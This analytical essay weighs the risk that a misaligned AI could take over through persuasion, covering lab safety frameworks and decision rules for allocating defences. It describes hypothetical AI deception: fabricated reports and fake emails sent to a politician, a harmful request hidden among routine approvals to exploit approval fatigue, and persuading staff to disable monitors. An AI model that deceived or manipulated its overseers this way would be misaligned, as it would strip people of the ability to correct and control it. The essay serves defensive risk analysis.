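*Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* describes a persuasive AI as an adviser who is right so often that users do worse if they ignore it. People often picture a salesman instead, whom they can distrust and send away. With the adviser, the danger is that the user never notices the one claim that is false.

In the essay's example, a politician once dismissed an AI's concerns about an infrastructure bill, and her state ended up spending $40 million on emergency repairs. Now the AI tells her that a longtime adviser is secretly undermining her. Her chief of staff has noticed that the adviser is often absent. The AI has fabricated a think-tank report in which his foreign-policy advice looks consistently poor. She also gets emails, some of them fake, from constituents demanding action on the issue he told her to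 ignore. When she asks for evidence in his favour, the AI gives her the weakest available. She seems to have half a dozen independent sources, but they all lead back to the AI.

The essay answers several objections:

- Governments might be slow to adopt AI. But in January 2026 the US defence secretary said that leading models would "very soon" be on every Pentagon network, classified or not.
- People resist beliefs that go against their interests. But an AI can present its advice as good for a politician's constituents and her re-election.
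- Somebody might expose the lie. But tobacco executives went on insisting that smoking was safe despite many attempts to correct them, and the AI would also choose and summarise much of what the politician reads. A rival AI could expose it only if it wanted to and had access to the evidence, and she might dismiss the discrepancy as an ordinary mistake.

The essay adds that politicians who distrust their AIs may lose to rivals who don't, because checking takes time. This is one of its better points, since it explains why sensible people might stop checking. The tobacco comparison is weaker because the executives profited from the false belief, whereas the politician stands to lose a good adviser.

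Occasional checks could easily miss a single lie. If an AI tells the politician 1,000 surprising things a year and she has time to investigate 50, random checks would catch a given lie only 5% of the time. But she is especially likely to investigate an accusation against a trusted colleague, who can also defend himself. The argument is therefore more convincing for small, dull decisions that add up, such as which reports reach her desk.

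One reader of the essay objected that "persuasion" is the wrong name for this problem. The reader argued that human technical advisers are often biased too, for example exaggerating threats in their own field, yet have not destroyed democracy. The reader expected the same of AI advisers, unless politicians could no longer follow the issues even with experts arguing on both sides. The author replied that an AI could influence far more decision-makers than a human expert can, and would do much more of their thinking for them. The reader agreed that people would be strongly tempted to defer to such an AI, but thought the cause would be its competence rather than its persuasive skill.

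An AI that is no better than a person at changing minds could still gain great influence by usually being right, and tests of persuasiveness wouldn't reveal the danger. Making people harder to manipulate might not help much either, because it is normally reasonable to defer to a reliable adviser. Finding out whether the adviser can be trusted would be more useful. The AI in the example does deceive the politician, though, and a takeover that depended on such lies would be persuasion-led even if the AI had no special talent for persuasion.

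### Reasons to rank persuasion lower

Research on human influence gives little reason to think that anyone can control a particular person. Sequences of requests have modest effects, and familiarity seems to help only up to a point. Montoya and colleagues reanalysed 81 studies in 2017 and found that people's liking for something peaks after 10 to 20 exposures and then declines. Flattery reliably makes the flatterer more popular, but it is much less reliable at winning favours. Psychologists also haven't found a group of exceptionally intelligent manipulators for AIs to imitate. Michels pooled 143 studies in 2022 and found that people with manipulative, narcissistic or psychopathic traits were no more intelligent than others, and if anything slightly less so.

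A sceptic can reasonably conclude from the evidence on short contact that a misaligned AI could not count on talking a chosen person into a serious crime, and that most protective effort would do more good elsewhere. The same conclusion is not reasonable for relationships that last for years.

Another sceptical argument is that societies resist manipulation. *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* responds to a friend who contrasted people with software, which can be working normally one minute and hacked the next. People adapt, and anyone who seeks power has rivals with good reason to resist, so a trick that worked on one official might fail on the tenth. The essay replies that revolutions are common and that some dictators have kept power for life. Resistance can also come too late. Other countries defeated Napoleon and Hitler only after years of war.

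A commenter on the same essay doubted that superhuman persuasion would come soon, because natural selection has long favoured good persuaders much more than good mathematicians, so humans may be closer to the limit in persuasion than in mathematics. AIs also get slower feedback on persuasion, since it can take a long time to find out whether an attempt worked. The commenter was unsure, given how well AIs already do on r/ChangeMyView.

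The evolutionary argument is a reason to think an AI is less likely to discover an extremely persuasive phrase that people have missed. It applies much less to advantages no human could have, such as the writing speed that seems to explain the AI's lead over coached debaters, or the ability to hold a million conversations at once.

Some people give persuasion less weight because they expect AIs to gain hard power without it. Steckler (2026), in *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios*, quotes a version of this story from the researcher Ajeya Cotra. In it, companies hand more and more work to AI agents until a "rogue swarm" controls a company and the development of later AIs. By then governments and armies may also depend on these systems, which would let the AIs seize hard power. Persuasion plays little part in this story, but like the politician who trusts her adviser, the companies have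 good reason to rely on such capable AIs.

Steckler himself thinks seizing hard power is much harder than such stories suggest. He wants policy advocates to focus on dangers well short of a takeover, such as poorly controlled AI in military settings, because many of the solutions would also help against a takeover. Doubts about hard power don't automatically justify spending more on persuasion, because someone can think both routes are unlikely.

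Competition may also leave an AI too little time to win over a whole society. The leading companies are within months of one another, so an AI with no equal might soon have rivals. It could still have enough time to win over the leaders of one company, especially if they already trusted it.

### What the disagreement depends on

The two camps are often imagining different targets and conditions:

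| Question | Persuasion looks more dangerous if | Persuasion looks less dangerous if |
|---|---|---|
| Whom must the AI move? | any of many insiders or ambitious people will do | it must win over most voters, or one unwilling person |
| How long does it have? | it can spend months or years with them | it has one conversation, or rivals are about to catch up |
| How much do they trust it already? | they rely on it every day and it is usually right | it is a stranger who obviously wants something |
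| How fast does society adapt? | the AI needs one irreversible act | it needs lasting support, and people can compare notes |

The sceptics' claim that no AI could reliably persuade a particular stranger to commit a crime is compatible with the claim in the essay on human proxies that an AI could find some willing partners among millions of people. The 2026 midterms support the sceptics' view only as it applies to strangers and voters.

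More time lets the AI build more trust, but also gives it more chances to make a mistake that somebody notices. Societies can adapt only to what they notice, so the argument that they push back applies best to mass propaganda and least well to quiet bias in an adviser's summaries. Nobody has good evidence on how long such bias could go unnoticed in an organisation that was looking for it.

### Google DeepMind's threshold for manipulation

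Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets "critical capability levels", at which a model could pose a severe risk unless the company takes precautions. Google DeepMind (2025) added a level for manipulation in September 2025 and kept it when it updated the framework in April 2026. A model reaches this level if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts", making large-scale harm more likely. The company calls the level exploratory because research on severe harm from manipulation is at an early stage. In its own studies, Google DeepMind (2026) measures how well a model's manipulation works and how readily the model attempts it.

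The framework treats manipulation as misuse, meaning that someone uses a model to harm other people. It covers misalignment in a separate section with its own thresholds, none of which is specifically for persuasion. A model reaches the lowest of these if it understands its situation and can evade basic oversight well enough that it might seriously undermine human control.

This division matters because the two sections protect different people. Once a model reaches a misuse threshold, Google DeepMind must judge that safeguards have made the remaining risk acceptable before releasing the model to outsiders, but not before its own staff use it. The laboratory story happens entirely among staff, so this requirement would not apply. The misalignment rules do cover high-risk internal use, so assessors could catch a model that manipulates employees if they think to test for manipulation as a way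 around oversight.

The framework recommends the same level of security against theft of model weights for manipulation as for cyberattacks and for biological and other weapons, and stricter security for models that greatly accelerate AI research. Google DeepMind doesn't recommend a higher level for manipulation because the harm would develop relatively slowly and society could defend itself against large-scale misuse. This is the sceptics' argument about societies pushing back. It is sensible for propaganda but much weaker for an engineer who gives an AI its own weights, because society would have no time to respond.

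### OpenAI's decision to stop tracking persuasion

OpenAI used to evaluate models for persuasion under its main safety policy. Its recent models had already reached "medium" risk when it stopped, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025). OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) now tracks biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. To qualify for tracking, a risk must meet five criteria:

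- Someone can identify a plausible way for the capability to cause severe harm.
- Tests can measure the capability.
- The harm would be severe, meaning thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.
- The harm would be new, in that nobody could have caused it at that scale or cost with the tools of 2021.
- The harm would be immediate or impossible to remedy.

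OpenAI concluded that persuasion does not meet these criteria but did not explain which ones it fails. It added that many of the problems need society-wide solutions. The decision is easy to defend if the worry is election propaganda, because propaganda is old, its effects are usually gradual, and it would be difficult to link a particular campaign to thousands of deaths.

The criteria lead to a different answer for takeover, which would be severe and, by definition, irreversible. The main obstacle is then measurement, because a company can't enforce a threshold that it has no way to test. In an earlier article, Linch judged that people understand AI's persuasive abilities substantially less well than its abilities in cybersecurity or mathematics. But a risk left out because nobody can measure it may still be large.

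OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) says the company will still address persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, restrictions on using its tools for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse such as influence operations. Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe, a policy research institute, told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as an issue for society and regulators instead of a core risk. Restrictions on campaigning would not stop a misaligned model from manipulating OpenAI's own staff.

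Manipulation by the model itself still appears in the framework as part of other capabilities. OpenAI's definition of "long-range autonomy" includes tricking people when a cyberattack requires it, and its definition of "undermining safeguards" includes deception. Both are research categories, which OpenAI studies but tracks less closely than the main three. If a model has long-range autonomy and is also dangerous enough in one of the tracked areas, OpenAI must report on its safeguards against misalignment. The framework therefore treats manipulation much as a hard-power scenario does, as a step that might help with something else.

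OpenAI treats hacking much more strictly than persuasion. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was revising the framework after its Astra model came close to the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. In September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that the model had reached it. With the right tools, Astra could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Under the 2025 framework, a Critical rating requires safeguards even during development, but an equally large advance in persuasion would not, by itself, have triggered any.

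### Anthropic and the European Union

In the October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic acknowledged that highly persuasive models could be dangerous. It set no threshold for persuasion, saying that the capability was not yet understood well enough for the company to make commitments about it. OpenAI also left persuasion out of its thresholds, but did not give poor understanding as its reason.

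The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to assess their most capable models for four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all signed, so OpenAI has agreed to assess harmful manipulation under the code even though its own framework doesn't track that risk.

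The Code's definition of harmful manipulation covers attempts to influence either large populations or important decision-makers, so it could apply to an AI that misleads a single minister. The Code lists loss of control as a separate risk, but an AI that manipulated its developers into giving it more access would fall under both. A company that assigned the two risks to different teams could easily miss such a case.

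## How should effort be divided when manipulability is unknown?

A laboratory or funder has to divide its budget between defences against hard power and against manipulation long before researchers settle how manipulable people are. Preparing only for the likelier kind of takeover usually wastes money, even if it correctly judges which kind that is, because the first measures against a threat tend to remove more risk than later ones.

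### Why the likelier threat shouldn't get everything

Suppose the laboratory with ten new security posts faces a 12% risk of a hard-power takeover and a 4% risk of a persuasion-led one, and each new post removes a quarter of the risk remaining on its side. (These numbers, like those in the examples below, are invented.) The first post on hard power removes 3 percentage points of risk, but a fifth would remove only 0.95. The first post on persuasion removes 1 point, so after four posts on hard power, the fifth does slightly more good on persuasion, even though a hard-power takeover started out three times as likely.

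If the laboratory places each recruit where they remove the most risk, seven end up on hard power and three on persuasion. The total remaining risk is then 3.3%, compared with 3.8% for an even split and 4.7% if all ten work on hard power. At the best split, the last unit of effort removes about the same amount of risk in each place:

seventh hard-power post (0.53 points) ≈ third persuasion post (0.56 points)

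If one of these were much larger than the other, moving someone across would lower the total.

The 4% already includes the uncertainty about manipulability. If the planner thinks there is a 30% chance that people are easily manipulated, for example, the 4% could be the average of an 11% risk in that case and a 1% risk if they are resistant. Even a planner who knew which was true would divide the ten recruits between hard power and persuasion, putting five on each if people were easily manipulated, or nine on hard power and one on persuasion if they were resistant.

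A funder also has to account for what others already spend. If other organisations have filled the first four hard-power posts, the funder should start with persuasion, even if it thinks hard power is the bigger threat overall.

There are exceptions. Some measures achieve almost nothing until they are complete, such as fitting locks to all four doors of a building, and then it is better to finish one job than to half-finish two. An AI may also study the defences and take the easier route. The planner should then aim to make the two routes equally hard, since extra protection on the harder one would achieve little. In the example, both aims lead to the same split because every post removes the same fraction of the remaining risk.

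### Expected value

The seven–three split comes from the expected-value rule, which means weighting each possible result by its probability and choosing the plan with the best average. In *Statistical Decision Functions* (1950), the mathematician Abraham Wald considered this the best solution when the decision-maker knows the probabilities.

Suppose a planner has the resources for only one of three plans. Plan A covers defences against hard power, plan B covers defences against persuasion, and plan C covers shared defences that help against both. For simplicity, assume that people are either resistant or easily manipulated, and that the planner thinks there is a 30% chance they are easily manipulated.

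| Plan | Takeover risk if people are resistant | Takeover risk if people are easily manipulated | Expected risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: hard-power defences | 4% | 20% | 8.8% |
| B: persuasion defences | 9% | 10% | 9.3% |
| C: shared defences | 6% | 12% | 7.8% |

If *p* is the chance that people are easily manipulated, then for each plan:

expected risk = (1 − *p*) × risk if resistant + *p* × risk if easily manipulated

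Plan C's expected risk is 0.7 × 6 + 0.3 × 12 = 7.8, which is the lowest here, although C is not the best plan in either case. Plan A is best when *p* is below 20%, C between 20% and 60%, and B above 60%.

Averaging suits this problem unusually well. With money, losing everything may be much more than twice as bad as losing half, so a planner first has to decide how bad each loss would be. Savage (1972), in *The Foundations of Statistics*, credits John von Neumann with pointing out that this difficulty disappears when a venture can only succeed or fail. If takeover either happens or doesn't, the expected risk is the overall chance that it happens. This assumes that all takeovers are equally bad and that the plans have no other important effects.

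The standard objection is that nobody can defend the 30%. Wald thought that in many problems such a probability either doesn't exist or is unknown. Manski (2019), in *Econometrics for Decision Making*, adds that statisticians have no agreed default for people who can't supply a credible probability, and that the choice of default affects the decision. A credible probability is hard to get for manipulability because experiments measure how far opinions move after a short chat, and converting that into a probability that an AI could win over an engineer takes a lot of guesswork.

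But the planner in the example can choose well without an exact probability. Someone who says 25% and someone who says 55% disagree a great deal about human nature, yet both should choose C. Mistakes near a threshold also matter little, because the plans on either side of it are almost equally good. At 15%, choosing C instead of A raises the expected risk by only half a point. The objection is strongest when defensible estimates run from 5% to 90%, because each of the three plans is best somewhere in that range.

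### Choosing for the worst case

For cases where the probability is unknown, Wald suggested choosing the plan whose worst result is least bad. The worst result is 20% for plan A, 10% for B and 12% for C, so a planner who follows this rule chooses B.

That choice does not depend on the probability that people are easily manipulated. The planner would still choose B if that probability were one in a million, and would then almost certainly face a 9% risk instead of plan A's 4%. Wald showed that, under general conditions, a worst-case choice is the same as an expected-value choice made with the least favourable probabilities. In this example, those probabilities make it certain that people are easily manipulated.

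Savage thought the rule could be absurd, and gave the example of a man who suspects his ladder is defective. He loses 1 unit if he replaces it. If he uses it, he gains 1 unit if it is sound and loses 10 through injury if it isn't. If he cares only about the worst result, he throws the ladder away no matter how many safety tests it passes, because a test could always be wrong.

The planner has the same problem with research. Suppose a study is right 90% of the time, and she will choose A if it finds that people are resistant and B if it doesn't. If people are easily manipulated, she will wrongly choose A 10% of the time, and her average risk will be 11%, compared with 10% if she always chose B. Under the worst-case rule, she should therefore ignore the study, even though following it would cut her risk from 9% to 4.5% if people are resistant.

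The rule makes more sense against an opponent. Its mathematics closely resembles von Neumann's theory of two-person games, in which the other player looks for the move that hurts most. A misaligned AI could do that when it chooses between hacking and persuasion, so it is reasonable to assume it will find the weakest defence. But it can't choose how manipulable people are to begin with. Worst-case thinking therefore helps in estimating the risks in the table, but it is a poor way to choose between the columns.

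It is also defensible as a precaution when it adds little risk. If plan B's risk with resistant people were 4.5% instead of 9%, choosing it would add at most half a percentage point of risk, and few people would object.

### Minimising the largest regret

Leonard Savage, a statistician, proposed a less pessimistic rule in *The Theory of Statistical Decision* (1951). Instead of asking how bad things could get, the planner asks how much worse a plan could turn out than the best plan for that case:

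regret = risk under the chosen plan − risk under the best plan for the way things turned out

The minimax regret rule is to choose the plan whose largest regret is smallest. If people are resistant, plan A is best, at 4%, so choosing B gives a regret of 5 points. If they are easily manipulated, B is best, at 10%, so choosing A gives a regret of 10 points.

| Plan | Regret if people are resistant | Regret if people are easily manipulated | Largest regret |
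|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| B | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| C | 2 | 2 | 2 |

C is therefore the best choice under minimax regret. Savage disliked the word "regret", partly because it suggests that people always find out how much better another choice would have been. Someone who prevents a takeover may never learn which plan would have been best.

Unlike the worst-case rule, this rule lets evidence change the choice. A planner who follows the 90% accurate study has an average regret of 0.5 points if people are resistant and 1 point if they are easily manipulated. Both are below plan C's 2 points, so under this rule she should follow the study. Manski similarly argues that, in medical trials, minimising regret usually comes close to choosing the treatment that did best, whereas the worst-case rule ignores the results.

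Savage thought the rule acceptable when its largest regret is small compared with the regret other serious options could produce in cases that aren't extremely unlikely. Plan C meets this condition if both kinds of people are realistic possibilities. Someone with a tip that A is better can't guarantee a regret of at most 2 points, because A's regret could be 10.

He also adapted the rule for groups whose members want the same thing but disagree about the probabilities, as many people who argue about AI persuasion do. Suppose a sceptic puts the chance that people are easily manipulated at 10%, and a colleague puts it at 70%. By the sceptic's estimate, plan A has the lowest expected risk, B would add 3.5 points of risk and C would add 1. By the colleague's estimate, B is best, A would add 5.5 points and C would add 0.5. Both therefore think C is slightly worse than their preferred plan, but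 not a serious mistake.

Savage called this group rule "flagrantly undemocratic", because one person's opinion counts as much as the same opinion held by a hundred. Members could also exaggerate their views to pull the compromise their way. For example, a sceptic who claimed to be certain that people are resistant would make plan B look worse than she thinks it is.

Minimax regret has a more basic weakness in that it ignores probabilities even when people have them. Savage imagined an even-money bet, made in the early 1950s, on whether petrol engines in American cars would be obsolete by 1970. A bettor following the rule would toss a coin to choose a side, though almost anyone would have bet against obsolescence. Likewise, a planner following it would choose plan C even if there were only a 1% chance that people are easily manipulated, when plan A would be almost 2 points better on average.

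The choice can also depend on options that nobody takes. A hypothetical plan D spends everything on persuading staff to follow security rules. Persuasion works better on people who are easily manipulated, so the risk is 4% if they are and 16% if they aren't. Plan D's largest regret is 12 points, so it isn't chosen. But because it would be the best plan if people are easily manipulated, it raises the regret of every other plan in that case by 6 points. The largest regrets become 16 for A, 6 for B and 8 for C, and the rule now favours B. Adding D wouldn't change how expected value or worst-case choice ranks A, B and C.

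Herman Chernoff, another statistician, thought this was a very serious flaw. Savage compared it to a shopper who switches from chicken to duck on learning that the butcher also has goose. But he thought it less strange for a committee, whose members might compromise on duck once goose became a possibility. Manski replies that breaking Chernoff's principle does no harm by itself. When minimax regret leads to a single choice, no other option is at least as good in every case and better in some.

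*Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* (2022) describes eight axioms, proposed by Jörg Stoye, that the rule satisfies and that together imply it. One is a weaker version of Chernoff's principle, which also appears in *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026). Under this version, adding a plan can change the choice among the others only if the new plan would be strictly the best in at least one case. A planner who uses regret should therefore check that every plan that would be best in some case could be carried out, and should leave out plan D if nobody could run it.

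In the preface to the 1972 edition of his book, Savage included minimax rules among the statistical devices he considered "ill-founded". He had concluded that personal probabilities were a better guide. That is a good reason to use minimax regret to check an expected-value calculation rather than replace it.

### Testing a plan against many futures

The three rules above assume that the planner can fill in the table, but in practice the 4% and the 20% are about as uncertain as the 30%. Lempert, Popper and Bankes call this "deep uncertainty" in their RAND study *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003). People face it when they don't know, or can't agree on, how the world works, how likely different outcomes are or how much each outcome matters.

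Their method, robust decision making, looks for a plan that does reasonably well compared with the alternatives across a wide range of plausible futures. The analysts first list the possible actions, the uncertainties, the ways of judging success and the possible relationships between them. A computer then combines these into hundreds to millions of scenarios and calculates each plan's regret in each one. The analysts look for scenarios where a promising plan does badly, revise the plan to handle them and test it again.

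The revised plan often includes instructions for changing course. A laboratory might begin with shared defences and decide in advance to move three people to countering persuasion if staff start approving requests they should refuse during security drills. When Lempert and colleagues applied the method to global sustainable development, they found no fixed strategy was robust.

They borrow regret from Savage but not his strict rule, which they think could give too much weight to unlikely disasters. They also suggest measuring regret relative to the best available result. On that measure, plan B's 5 extra points are worse than plan A's 10, because B's more than double a 4% risk, while A's only double a 10% risk. Plan C's largest relative regret is 50%, so C still does best. A planner choosing only between A and B would have to decide which measure matters more.

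The method can also use probabilities. Lempert and colleagues recommend asking how far the probabilities would have to shift before the conclusion changed, which the 20% and 60% thresholds show. For a planner, this is usually a better question than whether 30% is correct. Lempert (2025), in *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty*, says the aim is to improve decisions rather than predictions. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026) similarly argues that governments can't base their policies on a single forecast of AI progress.

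Robust decision making still requires someone to judge which futures are plausible and how much regret is acceptable, and both judgements implicitly rely on probabilities. If the analysts include every imaginable future, no plan will do well in all of them. Lempert and colleagues accept that choosing a strategy means treating the futures in which it fails as less important, and they ask decision-makers to be explicit about which futures those are. For AI takeover, the models that generate the scenarios would also rest on very little data, so even a very large set of scenarios could share the same mistake.

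### If shared defences work less well

Plan C has done well so far partly because the invented numbers favor it. Its risk is never more than 2 points above the lowest available. Real measures meant to counter both threats might counter neither well, so the comparison should also cover worse versions of C. The planner still puts the chance that people are easily manipulated at 30%, and plans A and B are unchanged.

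| Plan C's risk (resistant, easily manipulated) | Plan C's expected risk | Probabilities at which C has the lowest expected risk | Plan C's largest regret | Choice by minimax regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6%, 12% | 7.8% | 20% to 60% | 2 | C |
| 7%, 13% | 8.8% | 30% to 40% | 3 | C |
| 8%, 14% | 9.8% | none | 4 | C |
| 10%, 16% | 11.8% | none | 6 | B |

A loss of one point in each case makes C's expected risk equal to A's. With a loss of two points, C is never the best plan, whatever the probability that people are easily manipulated. The planner should then choose A if she thinks that probability is below a third, and B if she thinks it is higher. So the argument for shared defences depends at least as much on how well they work as on how manipulable people are.

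Minimax regret still favours C after the two-point loss, even though nobody who relied on probabilities would choose it. This happens because the planner has considered only three complete plans. Savage also allowed choosing a plan at random. Choosing A with a probability of one third and B with a probability of two thirds gives an average regret of 3.3 points in either case, less than the weakened C's 4.

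The planner could divide the money between A and B instead of drawing lots, which nobody should do with a laboratory's security. If returns diminish, spending a third of the budget on A's measures and two thirds on B's should do at least as well on average as the lottery. A planner with poor shared defences would therefore do better to buy some of each specialised kind.

Shared defences might also fail in only one of the two cases. Suppose plan C relies on staff to approve risky actions, which works as well as before if people are resistant but leaves a 16% risk if they are easily manipulated. Plan C's expected risk rises to 9%, slightly above A's 8.8%, and its largest regret rises to 6 points, so B is the minimax regret choice. A measure that depends on people's judgement may seem to protect against both threats but fail when an AI is good at changing that judgement.

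## Is it worse to overestimate or to underestimate manipulability?

Arriving at an airport ten minutes late is usually far worse than arriving ten minutes early. *Loss Functions* (2008), an encyclopedia entry, gives this as an example of asymmetric loss, in which an error in one direction does more harm than an equal error in the other. Someone planning against AI takeover might assume, to be safe, that people are easier to manipulate than they probably are. That makes sense only if underestimating manipulability is the worse mistake, and how much worse it is limits how far the planner should raise the estimate.

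### How far to lean

A newspaper seller buys each copy for 20 pence and sells it for £1. Every copy she is short costs her 80 pence in lost profit, and every copy left over costs her 20 pence. She does best by ordering enough to meet demand on 80% of days, even though she will usually have some left.

Manipulability can be treated the same way. Let *u* be the cost of each unit by which a planner underestimates it, and *o* the cost of each unit by which she overestimates it. Preparing for slightly more manipulability saves *u* if the true level is higher and wastes *o* if it isn't. She should keep going until

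chance that the true level is no higher than the planned one = *u* ÷ (*u* + *o*)

In 1969 the economist Clive Granger analysed forecasting when errors in one direction are worse than errors in the other. *Optimal Prediction Under Asymmetric Loss* (Christoffersen and Diebold, 1997) builds on his work and shows that the best forecast is a quantile of the forecaster's beliefs, determined by how much worse one error is than the other. If overestimating and underestimating by the same amount are equally bad, the best forecast is the median. If underestimating is four times as bad, it is the 80th percentile, the level that the planner is 80% sure the truth does not exceed.

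Suppose she wants to know how many of a laboratory's 200 employees an AI could win over in a year. She thinks there is a 20% chance each of none, one, two and four, and a 10% chance each of three and twenty. Every susceptible employee she fails to prepare for costs 4 units, and every one she prepares for needlessly costs 1. (These numbers, like those in the later examples, are invented.)

| Number of employees she prepares for | Average cost |
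|---|---|
| 2 (the median) | 9.8 |
| 4 (the 80th percentile) | 8.3 |
| 20 (the worst case) | 16.3 |

Preparing for the worst case leads to almost twice as much loss as the best plan, and far more than ignoring the asymmetry between the two errors. It would be the right choice here only if underestimating manipulability were at least nine times as bad as overestimating it.

The rule assumes that each further unit of error adds the same harm, so she would still prepare for four if the worst case were 200 employees instead of 20. Christoffersen and Diebold also study losses that grow at an increasing rate as an underestimate gets larger. If her beliefs follow a bell curve, doubling their spread doubles how far she should lean under the simple rule but quadruples it under this steeper one. So a planner who thinks large underestimates are disproportionately dangerous should lean much further when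 she knows little.

Whichever error is worse, any adjustment for it belongs in the plan and not in the estimate. If researchers raise their estimates of manipulability to be safe and the planner then prepares for the 80th percentile, they have adjusted twice for the danger of underestimating.

### Choosing between two plans

With only two plans to choose from, the rule becomes a threshold. *Loss Functions* derives it for a forecaster deciding whether to raise an alarm. She should raise it if the probability of trouble exceeds the loss from a false alarm divided by the sum of that loss and the loss from missing real trouble.

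Suppose that only plans A (hard-power defences) and B (persuasion defences) are available. Choosing A wrongly gives a regret of 10 points, and choosing B wrongly gives a regret of 5:

threshold for switching to B = 5 ÷ (10 + 5) = one third

The planner should therefore switch to B once she thinks there is a one-in-three chance that people are easily manipulated, instead of waiting until it is more likely than not. But at the 30% assumed earlier, A is still slightly better, even though underestimating manipulability is twice as bad as overestimating it.

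### What underestimating costs

The most direct harm is that overseers approve things they should stop. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes "approval fatigue", in which people who supervise AI agents get so many permission requests that they stop paying attention. They are also prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Anthropic and the AI company Perplexity both named approval fatigue as a core weakness in their responses to a US government consultation.

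Exploiting this takes hardly any persuasive skill. An AI could put one harmful request after 200 harmless ones. A laboratory that tested only how well its engineers resist arguments might therefore underestimate how easily they can be manipulated.

Overseers may also stop admitting that they don't know. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) describes five experiments in which people given AI advice almost never said "I don't know", even though the advice was usually wrong. When no money was at stake, they answered more questions than people without the AI but got fewer right, so some of them must have given up answers they would have got right alone. Paying for accuracy partly corrected this. This matters for security because an engineer who says "I don't know" will probably ask someone else before approving a request.

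People learn whom to trust if they find out who was right. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants discussed reasoning questions with an AI that argued for a particular answer. When they saw the correct answer after each conversation, they came to follow a reliable AI 67% of the time and an unreliable one 21%. Without that feedback, they followed the reliable AI 38% of the time and the unreliable one 48%. In the first experiment, an AI that had been right four times in a row then persuaded participants of a false answer at a rate well above chance, although only 24 students faced that situation.

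An engineer who approves a request to switch off a monitor may never get such feedback on her mistake, because it would have come from the monitor. But the experiments tested students on puzzles, often on subjects they knew little about. The results are therefore better evidence about routine approvals outside an engineer's expertise than about requests she knows are dangerous.

Persuasive advice can do harm even if the AI is well-meaning. Suppose a company trains its AI to get better at moral philosophy, using professional philosophers' ratings of its arguments. This rewards arguments that philosophers find convincing, which may not be correct. The AI could sincerely recommend a bad policy and persuade a government to make it permanent. The risks for plans A and B don't include this outcome because it isn't a takeover, but it adds to the harm that could come from assuming that people will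 see through a bad argument.

Finally, the people an AI influences also judge every other risk, which is part of Linch's worry about false beliefs. A security director who wrongly trusts an AI's reports may underfund the laboratory's defences against hacking. The AI may even convince her that her staff are hard to manipulate.

### Failure that nobody notices

Ginis and Klein call for a defence of human minds like the one companies are organising for software. They point out that cyberattacks usually come to light eventually, whereas attacks on people's beliefs often don't. People know when they have lost money, but they may not notice that a belief has changed, and if they do, they will usually find a justification for the new one.

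*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* describes two experiments in which 2,582 people wrote about social issues while an AI suggested biased ways to finish their sentences. Their attitudes moved towards the AI's position, and most didn't realise that the suggestions were biased or had influenced them. According to The Transmitter, most called the suggestions "reasonable and balanced". Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* reports that the suggestions could affect people who ignored them, and those people would have had even less reason to suspect any influence.

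Satisfaction surveys may not help much either. In an experiment in *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026), an AI that adapted its advice to each participant's context moved participants' rankings closer to its own without changing how they rated it. They did report feeling more influenced, so asking directly about influence may detect some influence that general ratings don't show.

An error that goes unnoticed does more harm because it lasts longer. Suppose underestimating manipulability does a laboratory 1 unit of harm a month and takes two years to discover, while overestimating it does 2 units a month and takes six months to discover. Underestimating then does 24 units of harm in total and overestimating does 12, even though underestimating does less harm each month.

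But overestimating can also go unnoticed. If a laboratory guards heavily against manipulation and sees none, the defences may be working, or nobody may have tried to manipulate its staff. If it also took two years to discover that the defences were unnecessary, the loss from overestimating would be 48 units, making it the worse mistake. The risk of not noticing a mistake is therefore a reason for caution only if a laboratory would notice unnecessary defences sooner than successful manipulation.

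### What overestimating costs

Money and staff used to defend against persuasion are not available for hard-power defences. If the staff of the laboratory with ten security posts turn out to be resistant to manipulation, splitting the posts evenly leaves a 3.1% risk of takeover, compared with 1.7% if nine posts go to hard power. If the staff turn out to be easily manipulated, putting nine posts on hard power leaves a 9.2% risk, compared with 5.5% for an even split. Overestimating manipulability therefore adds 1.4 percentage points of risk, and underestimating it adds 3.7. Underestimating is worse in this example, but 1.4 points is still a substantial increase.

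People who fear manipulation may also refuse good advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) distinguishes over-reliance, which is accepting incorrect advice, from under-reliance, which is rejecting correct advice. A warning that makes people reject everything an AI tells them prevents over-reliance but causes under-reliance. For example, a security team might ignore an AI that has found a real flaw in the servers.

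Some precautions against manipulation appear to have little downside. In two experiments with 3,208 Americans, Orchinik and Rand (2026, *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*) had some participants read a short warning that AI models can be instructed to persuade and may present information selectively. The warning cut the AI's effect on their political attitudes by about half (interval 37% to 60%). Their trust in AI fell by only 0.8 points out of 100, which could easily have been chance. Orchinik and Rand did not test whether the warning also made people resist accurate advice.

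Warnings made no difference in the experiments with biased writing assistants. This may be because someone talking to a chatbot can see the argument and discount it, whereas someone who accepts a suggested ending to her sentence has written the argument herself. If so, a laboratory could easily protect its staff against open persuasion and still leave them vulnerable to biased summaries and drafts.

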